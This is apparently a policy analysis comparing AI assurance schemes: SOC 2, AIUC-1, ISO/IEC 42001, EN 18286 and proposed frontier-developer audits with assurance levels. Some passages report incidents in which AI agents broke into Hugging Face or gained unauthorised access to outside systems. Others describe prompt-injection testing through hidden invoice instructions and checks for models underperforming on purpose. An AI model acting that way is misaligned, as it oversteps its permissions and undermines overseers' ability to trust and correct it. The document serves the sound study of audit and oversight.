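In November 2026 the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria for how a company describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These changes could matter more to a buyer of AI than the new points of focus, because a company must meet the description criteria in every SOC 2 report.

Much of what a buyer needs is a simple description of the system. A company might say that its agent uses a specific version of another developer's model, can read customers' files, can send email without approval and keeps conversations for 30 days. The auditor could check each statement without measuring the model's performance, and the buyer would know which risks to ask about. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast for companies and auditors, lists system descriptions among the parts of a SOC examination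 that AI may affect, along with risk assessment, governance and controls. It also covers AI that a company uses internally to write software or operate controls, and that customers might never see.

Commenters should check whether each AI disclosure is in the criteria or in the accompanying guidance. In 2022 the AICPA changed only the guidance, according to EY. If it does the same for AI, a company could argue that it has described its system adequately without naming the model. If a criterion requires the company to name the model, omitting the name could lead to a qualified opinion.

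### What AIUC-1 adds

AIUC took a different approach and wrote a separate standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. It believes businesses hesitate to use AI because they don't know which tools to trust or who will be held accountable if something goes wrong (Insurance Journal, 2025). A company whose agent is certified under AIUC-1 can buy insurance against the agent's mistakes.

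Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* gives the most useful independent account. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has also written about SAS 70 and SOC 2, counts more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC maps the controls to two public catalogues of threats, one from the US non-profit MITRE and the other from OWASP, a community of software security specialists. The society domain covers the most extreme harms, and AIUC describes it as guardrails against cyber misuse and threats to national security, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

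As Schellman describes the process, AIUC's own staff first help a company fix gaps in its policies, practices and technology. AIUC then attacks the agent in simulated scenarios to check for hallucinations (made-up answers), prompt injection (the kind of manipulation in the CV example), data leaks, unsafe tool use and harmful outputs. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company conforms to the standard. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit happens once a year.

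In the technical test of a payments agent, testers might send it thousands of invoices with hidden instructions and count how often it pays the wrong account. A SOC 2 auditor would be more likely to check that the company has a rule against unapproved payments and to inspect a sample of approvals. The technical test could reveal a weakness the company didn't know about and so never wrote a control for.

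AIUC accepted Schellman as its first auditor. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, announced provisional accreditation in May 2026, and Sensiba, an accounting firm, also has provisional accreditation. The British standards body BSI offers the audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The auditor for an AIUC-1 certificate is therefore not necessarily an accounting firm.

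Some of the certified companies work in the audit profession or sell to it. Fieldguide (2026) obtained a certificate for agents that accounting firms use in audit and advisory work, with Schellman as the auditor. KPMG announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to have an AIUC-1-certified AI capability. According to its announcement, AIUC's consortium of security leaders had more than 250 members, up from about 60 in Schellman's earlier announcement. The numbers show growing interest among the people who approve software purchases. They provide little evidence about whether certified agents fail less often, and nobody has yet published a comparison of failure rates between certified and uncertified agents.

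### AIUC's several roles and the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. According to Schellman, AIUC staff also help companies fix their gaps, and AIUC later tests the result. Schellman itself only assesses companies under the scheme and does not advise them.

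AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents failed. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. Suppose certifying a doubtful agent would bring in $100,000 in fees and premiums, and the agent has a 5% chance of causing a $5 million insured loss. The expected loss is $250,000, so an insurer that bore all of it would refuse. If AIUC bore only a tenth and other insurers bore the rest, its expected loss would be $25,000, and it would expect to profit from issuing the certificate. These figures are invented, but how losses are divided matters because AIUC offers the insurance through Lloyd's of London, a market in which many underwriters share risks.

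Insurance also makes AIUC care most about losses that a policy covers. An agent that leaks a customer's files could lead to a claim, but one that gives thousands of people slightly bad advice may never do so, because few of them will notice or be able to prove what they lost.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

The trade press reported a partnership between the AICPA and AIUC on 19 October 2026, ten days before the news of the draft criteria. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes their product as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

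Each part can show a buyer risks that the other might miss. A SOC 2 auditor examines the company behind the agent, including its access controls, incident handling and supplier reviews, while AIUC tests the agent for its certificate. The auditor might find that half the company's engineers could change the agent without approval, and AIUC's tests might show that a hidden sentence in an invoice could redirect a payment.

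AIUC gains a recognised partner. Zeltser objected that AIUC-1 is a "standard" only on AIUC's own authority, since no outside body accredits its auditors. The AICPA's support makes AIUC-1 more credible to buyers, but it isn't accreditation. The AICPA gains a way to offer tests of AI agents before its own criteria take effect. But it now promotes a private company's certificate while writing public criteria on the same subject, and people commenting on the draft could reasonably ask how it will keep the two roles separate.

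Buyers should check whether the accountant's opinion covers the agent's test results or only the SOC 2 controls. If it covers only the controls, the accountant has vouched that they worked, but only AIUC has certified that the agent passed its tests, even if both documents arrive in one package. There is also a dispute about whether test results can support an accountant's opinion at all.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

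The Cloud Security Alliance, which contributed to AIUC-1, has its own list of controls, the AI Controls Matrix. In June 2026 it released auditing guidelines for version 1.1, with separate documents for different companies in the AI supply chain:

- Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is for companies that develop, train and distribute models.
- Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) is for companies that build products on those models.
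- Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is for organisations that use the products.

In the hiring example, the model's developer would follow the first document, the maker of the hiring software the second, and the employer the third. This division helps with SOC 2's carve-out problem. If the software maker's auditor excludes the model developer, the employer can ask the developer for evidence that it follows the guidelines for its role. The third document is also useful because an employer can misuse good software, for example by ignoring its warnings about low confidence.

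An accountant could attach these controls to a SOC 2 report, as the Alliance's 2022 model report does with its older Cloud Controls Matrix. The auditor would then have specific AI controls to test, whereas the AICPA's draft leaves the company to design its own.

| | AICPA draft criteria | SOC 2+ with the AI Controls Matrix | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements | The AICPA, after public comment | The Cloud Security Alliance, added to the AICPA's criteria | AIUC, with outside contributors |
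| What the assessor looks at | A company's controls over a service | The same, plus AI controls for the company's role | An agent and the controls around it |
| Who does the work | An accounting firm | An accounting firm | AIUC tests the agent; an auditor that AIUC accepts reviews the evidence |
| Direct tests of the AI's behaviour | Not required by the AI points of focus | Only if the auditor or a particular control calls for them | Yes, with quarterly repeats |
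| What the reader gets | An opinion with a list of tests | An opinion that also covers the added criteria | A certificate with an audit report behind it |

A company could use all three, and the overlap would save some work. But a buyer might wrongly treat them as interchangeable and accept whichever one the supplier has.

### Whether any of this measures behaviour

Critics object that a company could satisfy every AI addition to SOC 2 without anyone outside the company learning how well its model works. Suppose the hiring software's maker reviews a sample of rankings every month and finds in March that the error rate has risen from 3% to 9%. Staff report this to management, as the procedure requires. The monitoring control has worked as designed, so the auditor notes no exceptions, and the report need not mention the 9% error rate.

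Some accountants accept this criticism. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* tells AI companies that traditional SOC reports don't validate a model's logic or check it for bias, and it offers agreed-upon procedures to fill the gap. For instance, an accountant might compare 500 past outputs with answers that both sides accept as correct and report that 463 matched. The buyer would get an accuracy figure, which SOC 2 does not require, but the accountant would give no opinion on whether it was good enough or whether the 500 cases were representative. Sensiba sells these procedures, but it also sells SOC 2 reports, so it has little reason to exaggerate their limits.

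Supporters of the extension can answer that AIUC-1 tests behaviour directly, and with more trials than any sample of paperwork could include. If an agent resisted all of 3,000 independent attacks, the formula for clean samples would give an upper limit of about 0.1% on its failure rate, compared with 11% for 25 clean approvals.

That bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Testers can't sample at random from attacks that people will invent next year, the way an auditor can sample approvals from a year's changes. A determined attacker will look for a method the testers left out. Even a true failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 failures for an agent that handled a million hostile messages. The pass mark matters too, since resisting every attack in the test is a much harder standard than resisting 95% of them.

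Zeltser also warns that AIUC-1 does not test everything it covers. In the safety and society domains, some controls depend on judgement, and a company may be able to meet them with documents alone. These domains cover harmful outputs and catastrophic misuse, so a certificate may provide the weakest evidence about the most serious harms. Schellman's description makes clear that AIUC does test for harmful outputs, but a buyer would have to read the audit report to find out which controls were tested.

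The supplier also decides what the testers see. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", according to Zeltser, so a company can choose which products to certify, and with which tools and data. A bank might buy a version that can move money after AIUC tested one that could only answer questions. Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

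## The case for building on ISO/IEC standards

AIUC-1 certifies AI agents without defining the term. ISO/IEC 22989, an international AI vocabulary published in 2022, defines an agent roughly as an automated system that senses its surroundings, responds to them and acts to achieve its goals. This definition covers many products that AIUC would never test, but it gives suppliers, buyers and auditors in different countries a common starting point.

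The vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), non-governmental bodies that jointly write information technology standards with national standards bodies. Supporters of this approach want an AI standard that uses internationally agreed terms and relies on certifiers whose competence a separate authority has checked. SOC 2, by contrast, belongs to a US accounting body, although auditors elsewhere can apply its criteria under ISAE 3000.

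Writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Anda Bologa calls the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark". Bologa argues that companies have turned to it because governments have struggled to produce clear rules. CEN, the European standards committee, approved the text without changes in March 2026, and the national standards bodies of 34 countries must now make it a national standard.

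### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation directs some part of its work. The requirements in 42001, which ISO/IEC (2023) wrote for organisations of any size that provide or use AI, run from clause 4 to clause 10. For the maker of the hiring software, they would work roughly as follows:

- Context (clause 4): the company determines its role, such as developer or provider, and whose needs matter, including job applicants. It writes down which activities the system covers.
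- Leadership (clause 5): top managers adopt an AI policy and make someone responsible for meeting the standard.
- Planning (clause 6): the company decides which risks are acceptable, assesses the risks it faces and chooses controls. It also assesses how the software could affect individuals and society.
- Support (clause 7): it provides money, competent staff and documentation.
- Operation (clause 8): it carries out the plans and repeats the risk and impact assessments.
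- Performance evaluation (clause 9): it measures results, audits itself and reports to management.
- Improvement (clause 10): it corrects whatever did not meet the requirements.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with other ISO management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already holds a 27001 certificate can therefore extend its existing committees and internal audits to AI.

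The company has the most discretion in clause 6, because it sets its own risk criteria. The hiring software's maker might decide to accept women being shortlisted slightly less often than similarly qualified men. An auditor can check that the company wrote this criterion down, applied it and considered the law, since the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But 42001 doesn't specify a maximum gap that the auditor could judge the company's choice against.

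Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for outsiders, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. The controls include testing a system before release, keeping logs of its operation, and recording where its data came from. A company doesn't have to adopt all of them, and it can add its own.

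Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company must explain its choice of controls in a statement of applicability, which lists every necessary control and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. This is stricter than the AICPA's draft for SOC 2, under which a company could skip a point of focus without telling readers why. If a company leaves out the 42001 control on event logs, for example, it must give a written reason, which the certifier can challenge.

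### How a company gets and keeps a certificate

The certifier follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and does the first audit in two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to check whether people follow the documented processes.

The auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. If the hiring software's maker had never assessed the impact on applicants, this would probably be a major nonconformity, and the company would have to fix it before getting a certificate. If the nonconformity is minor, such as a single missing training record, the certifier can accept a plan to correct it. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

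A certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and does a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. Openlayer, which sells AI testing software, estimates that the first audit costs $5,000 to more than $30,000 and that certification takes six to twelve months.

A developer could replace its main model several times in the three years between full audits. The certificate would remain valid because it covers how the company manages its models, and the company can follow the same process for each new one. This makes certification practical for companies that change models often, but a buyer can't infer from the certificate that an auditor has looked at the current model.

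### Who checks the certifier

Private certifiers, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Accreditation bodies can also have their own work assessed by their counterparts abroad, which helps a certificate issued in the United States gain acceptance in Japan.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 with extra rules for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) would bar a certifier from advising its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It would also bar the certifier from doing their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment".

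AIUC's arrangement would break these rules, because AIUC staff help companies fix gaps before AIUC tests and certifies their agents. A certifier under 42006 may point out a weakness during an audit but may not recommend a specific solution. It may teach generic public courses, so it can still earn money by helping companies prepare.

The draft also requires the audit team to know the relevant technical field. A certifier of the hiring software would need people who understand language models and recruitment, though no single auditor has to know both. The certifier must also have insurance or an equivalent arrangement to cover losses caused by its own failings. The audit's length depends partly on how many people take part in the AI life cycle. This rule is sensible for most companies, but a small team can now build a very capable system with AI doing much of the work, and its headcount would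 be a poor guide to how much there is to examine.

Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* describes how ANAB, the US accreditor, approved one of these certifiers, Schellman. ANAB watched Schellman audit two companies, gave feedback on each audit, and then visited its office to examine the firm's own procedures. The process took about eight months, and in September 2024 Schellman became the first certifier ANAB accredited for 42001.

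ANAB originally expected certified companies to make their algorithms transparent. Schellman objected that few companies would reveal proprietary information, and ANAB dropped the requirement. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, sees this as a case of a practitioner correcting an unworkable rule. The rule may well have been unworkable, but dropping it also suited the clients Schellman hoped to win. It also left open how an auditor should examine bias and hallucinations without seeing inside the product.

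ANAB accredited Schellman ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the earliest accredited certificates were issued while the accreditor and certifier were still working out how to do these audits. Britain's accreditation service approved its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, BSI, in January 2026, according to CEPA.

### What the companion standards supply

ISO/IEC 42001 mostly specifies what a company should manage and leaves the methods to other documents. Several other ISO/IEC standards provide definitions or methods that an auditor could use as criteria, which would make companies' claims easier to compare.

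| Standard | What it supplies | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 22989 (2022) | Definitions of AI terms and of roles such as provider and customer | Everything else |
| 42005 (2025) | Guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society | How much harm is acceptable |
| 12792 (2025) | A classification of the information that different people may need about an AI system | How good the disclosed results must be |
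| 25059 (2023) | A list of quality characteristics, including robustness and how far users can control the system | The required level of each |
| TS 4213 (2022) | Methods for measuring how well a model sorts items into categories | The pass mark |
| 5259 series (from 2024) | Terms, measures and processes for data quality | How good the data must be |

None of these sets a general threshold for good performance. A model that makes one error in fifty may be very useful for filing email but could be dangerous for reading cancer scans, so committees writing for every industry can agree much more easily on how to count errors than on how many to allow.

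TS 4213 shows how much a shared method can add even without a threshold. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. The software shortlists 80 applicants, of whom 60 are suitable. It has made the right decision about 60 suitable people and 880 unsuitable ones, so the supplier can truthfully advertise 94% accuracy, even though software that rejected everyone would be 90% accurate.

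Two other measures are more informative. Precision, the share of shortlisted people who are suitable, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall, the share of suitable people whom the software shortlists, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. An employer that struggles to fill jobs would care most about the 40 suitable people it never sees. If every supplier calculated and reported the same measures in the same way, the employer could compare products, though it would still have to decide whether 60% recall is good enough.

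TS 4213 applies more narrowly to AI that writes text. A classifier chooses from a fixed set of categories, but a chatbot can give thousands of acceptable answers to one question and make many kinds of mistakes. Someone could label the answers "correct" or "wrong" and apply the same measures, but the quality of the result would depend on the labeling.

Companies also set their own requirements for data quality. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the definition in the 5259 series, which counts data as good if they meet "the organization's data requirements for a specific context". A company that requires little of its training data could therefore meet the definition easily. The series does give auditors common measures, such as completeness and accuracy, so companies can at least report on their data in the same terms.

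Some of the vocabulary is also ageing. The definitions in 22989 date from before the release of ChatGPT, and 42001 cites the 2022 edition, so later changes to the vocabulary don't automatically apply to it. Desai told Accounting Today, apparently in late 2024, that none of the existing frameworks covered agentic AI. A 42001 audit can still include agents, because it is about how a company manages its systems, but the company and its auditor have to work out the specific risks themselves.

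ISO/IEC has also been developing a series on testing AI (42119) and a framework for designing AI certification schemes (42007). These matter more to a buyer interested in how an AI system behaves than another management standard would. BSI already offers tests of AI models, and *EN 18286*, a BSI webinar (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), lists TS 4213 and ISO/IEC documents on bias and robustness among the sources of BSI's metrics.

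### European standards for the AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a company complies with the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system, meaning documented processes for making sure the product complies with the law.

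Naderi and colleagues compare Article 17 with 42001 item by item. They find nothing in 42001 on reporting serious incidents to the authorities, dealing with regulators or planning how to demonstrate compliance. Other items overlap only partly. For example, the Act requires data management procedures, but a company following 42001 can exclude the data controls in Annex A if it justifies doing so. The Act also requires providers to monitor each product after sale, while 42001 requires a more general evaluation of the organisation's performance.

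The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have therefore written EN 18286, a quality management standard for Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the AI Act. It applies to a defined set of AI systems and covers each one from conception to retirement. In general ISO usage, quality means meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties, but in EN 18286 it means meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. The interests of a rejected job applicant therefore count as much as those of the employer who bought the software.

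The work done for 42001 is still useful. BSI's presenters find that the two standards overlap heavily in leadership, planning, staff competence, documentation and internal review. A company certified to 42001 would mainly need to add requirements, test records, technical files and incident procedures for each system. BSI sells certification and would gain from companies wanting both standards, but its comparison clearly shows the limits of 42001.

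The Commission has cited EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, lists it as applying from 14 October 2026. Because of this citation, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 does not carry the same presumption, even though CEN has adopted it as a European standard. Articles from the summer, including CEPA's, which describe the recognition of EN 18286 as still to come, are out of date.

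The presumption covers only Article 17. In July, Naderi and colleagues listed five more draft standards:

- prEN 18228, on risk management
- prEN 18284, on data governance
- prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight
- prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness
- prEN 18282, on cybersecurity

The standard on accuracy and robustness could do the most to connect these standards with measured results. The Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. A shared European method would make those statements comparable.

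The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products like medical devices. The amending text, on EUR-Lex, cites delays in preparing the standards. The process has also been criticised as secretive. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the official who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the writing of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This criticism weakens the claim that international standards have more legitimacy than an accounting body's. The AICPA publishes its draft criteria for anyone to read and comment on, whereas ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31 pages of 42006.

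The Act requires an outside assessment for only some high-risk AI. For AI in products that already need third-party approval, such as many medical devices, an officially designated assessor, called a notified body, examines the technical documentation and can run its own tests if it finds the provider's inadequate. Under Article 43, however, the maker of hiring software assesses its own product, so an employer that wants independent assurance would have to ask for it separately. BSI, which sells assessments, overstates the requirement on one slide, where it claims that every provider and deployer of high-risk AI will need a third-party assessment.

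EN 18286 would also fit poorly with AI outside the high-risk categories. BSI's presenters judge that about 16% of its clauses become empty for such products, because the law imposes no corresponding duties. They warn that certified "quality" could then mean almost nothing unless the company declares which requirements it is using instead. A general AI disclosure standard could borrow EN 18286's focus on individual systems, but would need its own benchmarks.

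### Using an ISO certificate and a SOC 2 report together

Much of the same evidence can be used in both ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 audits. When the hiring company's engineers approve a change to the model, they create a record that a 42001 auditor can use to check life-cycle controls and a SOC 2 auditor can use to check change management. Both auditors can also use supplier reviews, incident logs, access lists and training records. The internal audits required by 42001 also give a SOC 2 auditor evidence that the company monitors its own controls. But a SOC 2 auditor has to test enough items from across the whole reporting period, so a certifier's few samples from one week in June would not be sufficient.

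| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages a stated range of AI activities | Controls over a named service |
| Time covered | Valid for three years, with yearly checks | A past period, usually six to twelve months |
| What a buyer normally sees | A short certificate with its scope | The system description, controls, tests, results and opinion |
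| A control that fails | A nonconformity the company must address, described in a confidential audit report | An exception that readers can see |
| AI content today | Controls for impact, data and the AI life cycle | Only what the company or the auditor brings in |
| Check on the auditor | Accreditation, including observed audits | A professional licence and the profession's rules |

A buyer learns much less from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than from a SOC 2 report. Readers of ANS's SOC 2 report can see the failed handbook control. If a 42001 certifier had found the same failure, it would have recorded a nonconformity and told ANS to correct it, but a customer who saw only the certificate would not have known. The advantage of certification is that the certifier can insist on a correction, whereas a SOC 2 auditor can report the same exception every year without the company having to fix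 it, provided the problem isn't serious enough to affect the opinion.

A company can name products in its certificate's scope, which can narrow the difference between certifying a management system and certifying a named system. Even so, the certifier has assessed how the company manages those products, and may have followed only a few of them through the process. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) presents scope helpfully by listing enterprise products individually and marking which ones fall under SOC 2 Type 2 and two ISO standards on security and privacy, though the list does not include 42001.

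An accreditor watches the certifier at work and checks that it has suitable AI expertise, whereas an accountant's licence mainly protects independence and good conduct. Some firms, such as Schellman, have both accreditation and a licence, but they still face pressure because the companies they examine pay them.

An accountant could also combine SOC 2 with ISO/IEC 42001 by testing a company against the Annex A controls in a "SOC 2+" report. The buyer would then get AI controls written by an international committee, along with the auditor's tests and results for each. For a careful buyer, this seems more useful than a separate SOC 2 report and 42001 certificate, though it would cost more than certification alone, and the report still would not have to include an error rate.

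### What AI companies have certified

Many of the largest AI suppliers hold 42001 certificates, and the stated scopes vary:

- Anthropic's covers its Claude models, their deployments and the research and development that supports them.
- OpenAI's covers the management system for developing and deploying its models and products.
- IBM's covers the management system for its Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.
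- Microsoft's covers Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI models offered through Azure, and Security Copilot, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.
- Salesforce lists its agent product Agentforce, its Einstein platform and Slack AI.

Amazon's cloud division and Google Cloud also have certificates for parts of their AI operations. The scopes for Anthropic and OpenAI come from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which took them from a public database of accredited certificates. Both scopes are unusually broad because they cover model development as well as the products customers buy.

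A customer who uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft therefore deals with two certificates. OpenAI's covers how the model was developed, and Microsoft's covers how Microsoft manages its service. Neither certificate shows who is responsible for testing the model for the customer's own use, such as sorting CVs for a hospital.

Bodkin and colleagues also report that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its statement of applicability. An outsider can therefore learn that each company has a management system for model development, but not which of the 38 controls it includes or why it left any out. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard and a date but no findings. Publishing the statement, perhaps with sensitive details removed, would make these certificates much more informative and take almost no work.

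### The objection that 42001 checks processes and not outcomes

The standards bodies accept that a good process doesn't guarantee a good result. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The standard's definition of a control includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

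Bodkin and colleagues argue more specifically that 42001 audits whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand what they are building. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so an engineer can approve a change without knowing how it works. A certifier would find the approval in the records but would not check whether the engineer understood the change. They propose that auditors question the people responsible for selected pieces of work, without AI assistance, and halt that work if nobody can explain it. Bodkin and colleagues have an interest in the proposal's success, but a SOC 2 examination would have the same gap.

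Recent events also show that the public can't take a certificate as a sign that a company will avoid serious incidents. Bodkin and colleagues point to incidents in 2026 involving unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Both companies held certificates that covered model development. The incidents don't prove that either company failed to meet 42001, which requires companies to manage risks and correct problems but doesn't forbid incidents.

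Defenders of 42001 can point out that its definition of performance includes the results that AI systems achieve, and that clause 9 requires the company to measure and evaluate performance. If the hiring software's error rate rose, a certifier should expect to see that the company noticed, compared the figure with its own objectives and decided what to do. An organisation with no measurements would struggle to pass the audit. But the company chooses the objectives and doesn't have to tell buyers the result.

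A product certification scheme could fill more of the gap. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products and services, a certifier can test the product itself against fixed requirements. The final draft of 42006 allows such a scheme to reuse a 42001 certificate, so the company doesn't have to repeat the same checks. For hiring software, the scheme might accept the certificate as evidence of good management, use TS 4213 to measure precision and recall on a set of applications the supplier hasn't seen, and require a minimum for each. The ISO/IEC documents supply most of what this scheme would need, but not the minimums, which someone who knows hiring would have to set.

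## The case for auditing frontier developers' safety claims directly

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can cause serious harm with a model it has only tested or used in-house. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved unreleased models. Testing hiring software against fixed minimums would protect employers and job applicants, but it would not have prevented those incidents. People who think unreleased models pose the gravest risks want auditors to examine the developer itself, including the parts that customers never see.

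Anthropic disclosed an example in August 2026. It uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 until April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An accurate report on the controls over Anthropic's customer products could still have missed this, because the traffic did not come through those products.

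*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for auditing developers directly. Its 48 authors come from universities, research institutes and organisations that assess AI, and they may not all agree with every claim. Some have an interest in the outcome, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate models for developers, and of the certifier AIUC.

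Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best and who keep their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. It leaves out companies that build products on other developers' models, but Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. SOC 2's carve-out method lets the company exclude that model from its audit.

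They don't think publishing more information would be enough, because some details would help attackers or competitors, and outsiders have reason to doubt a company that checks its own work. Even an honest company can miss things. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, including one or more that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling files to share with METR. Anthropic found the incident without METR's help, but might have missed it if it hadn't been preparing files for an outsider.

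### What the auditor would examine

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse of a model, for example in cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal or making harmful errors
- information security, including theft of a model or of users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company because a finding can be correct about one part and misleading about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

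- The auditor examines the best-known product, while the company also runs a riskier internal model with wider permissions.
- The company changes the model's instructions, filters or tools after the audit, so the same model behaves differently.
- The parts are safe separately but not together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when it can use tools over many steps.
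- The company protects its public service well but leaves its training systems exposed, so a thief could take the model and run it without any filters.

To avoid these errors, an auditor would examine the developer's models and systems, its governance and its computing hardware. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If a developer can't account for how it used its chips, it may not fully understand its own activities, or it may be hiding a training run.

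The proposal has eight design principles. Besides the range of risks, the whole-company view and a scale of assurance levels, they cover how auditors should work:

- Access should be deep, with safeguards for secrets. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference.
- Monitoring should match the pace of change. An auditor might review governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident, and use software to watch settings that change daily. Findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding.
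- Auditors should be independent experts who disclose their financial ties and observe waiting periods when moving between audit and industry jobs. The authors also want alternatives to payment by the audited company.
- The work should be rigorous, and auditors should be able to choose their own measures, whereas Lam and colleagues would leave the testing to the company.
- Reports should be clear and follow a standard structure. The board would get the full text, as would regulators in some cases, and the public might get a summary.

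### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, indicate how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company. The costs below are estimates that Brundage and colleagues describe as highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration and access | Example of a conclusion | Deception it could rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of several model versions with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Tests found no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | None; the auditor takes most company statements on trust | $300,000–$600,000 |
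| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the inside of key systems, training logs, computing records, incident records and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules | Selective reporting of good test results in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Most concealment, except tampering with the monitoring tools or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
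| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware itself, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The company is obeying agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Nearly all deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. An AAL-1 auditor would put its own test questions to the model, with and without the safety filters. But the developer could give the auditor a weaker model than the one it sells. An AAL-2 auditor would guard against this by comparing statistical signatures of the two models. The auditor would also repeat some of the developer's tests and look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming.

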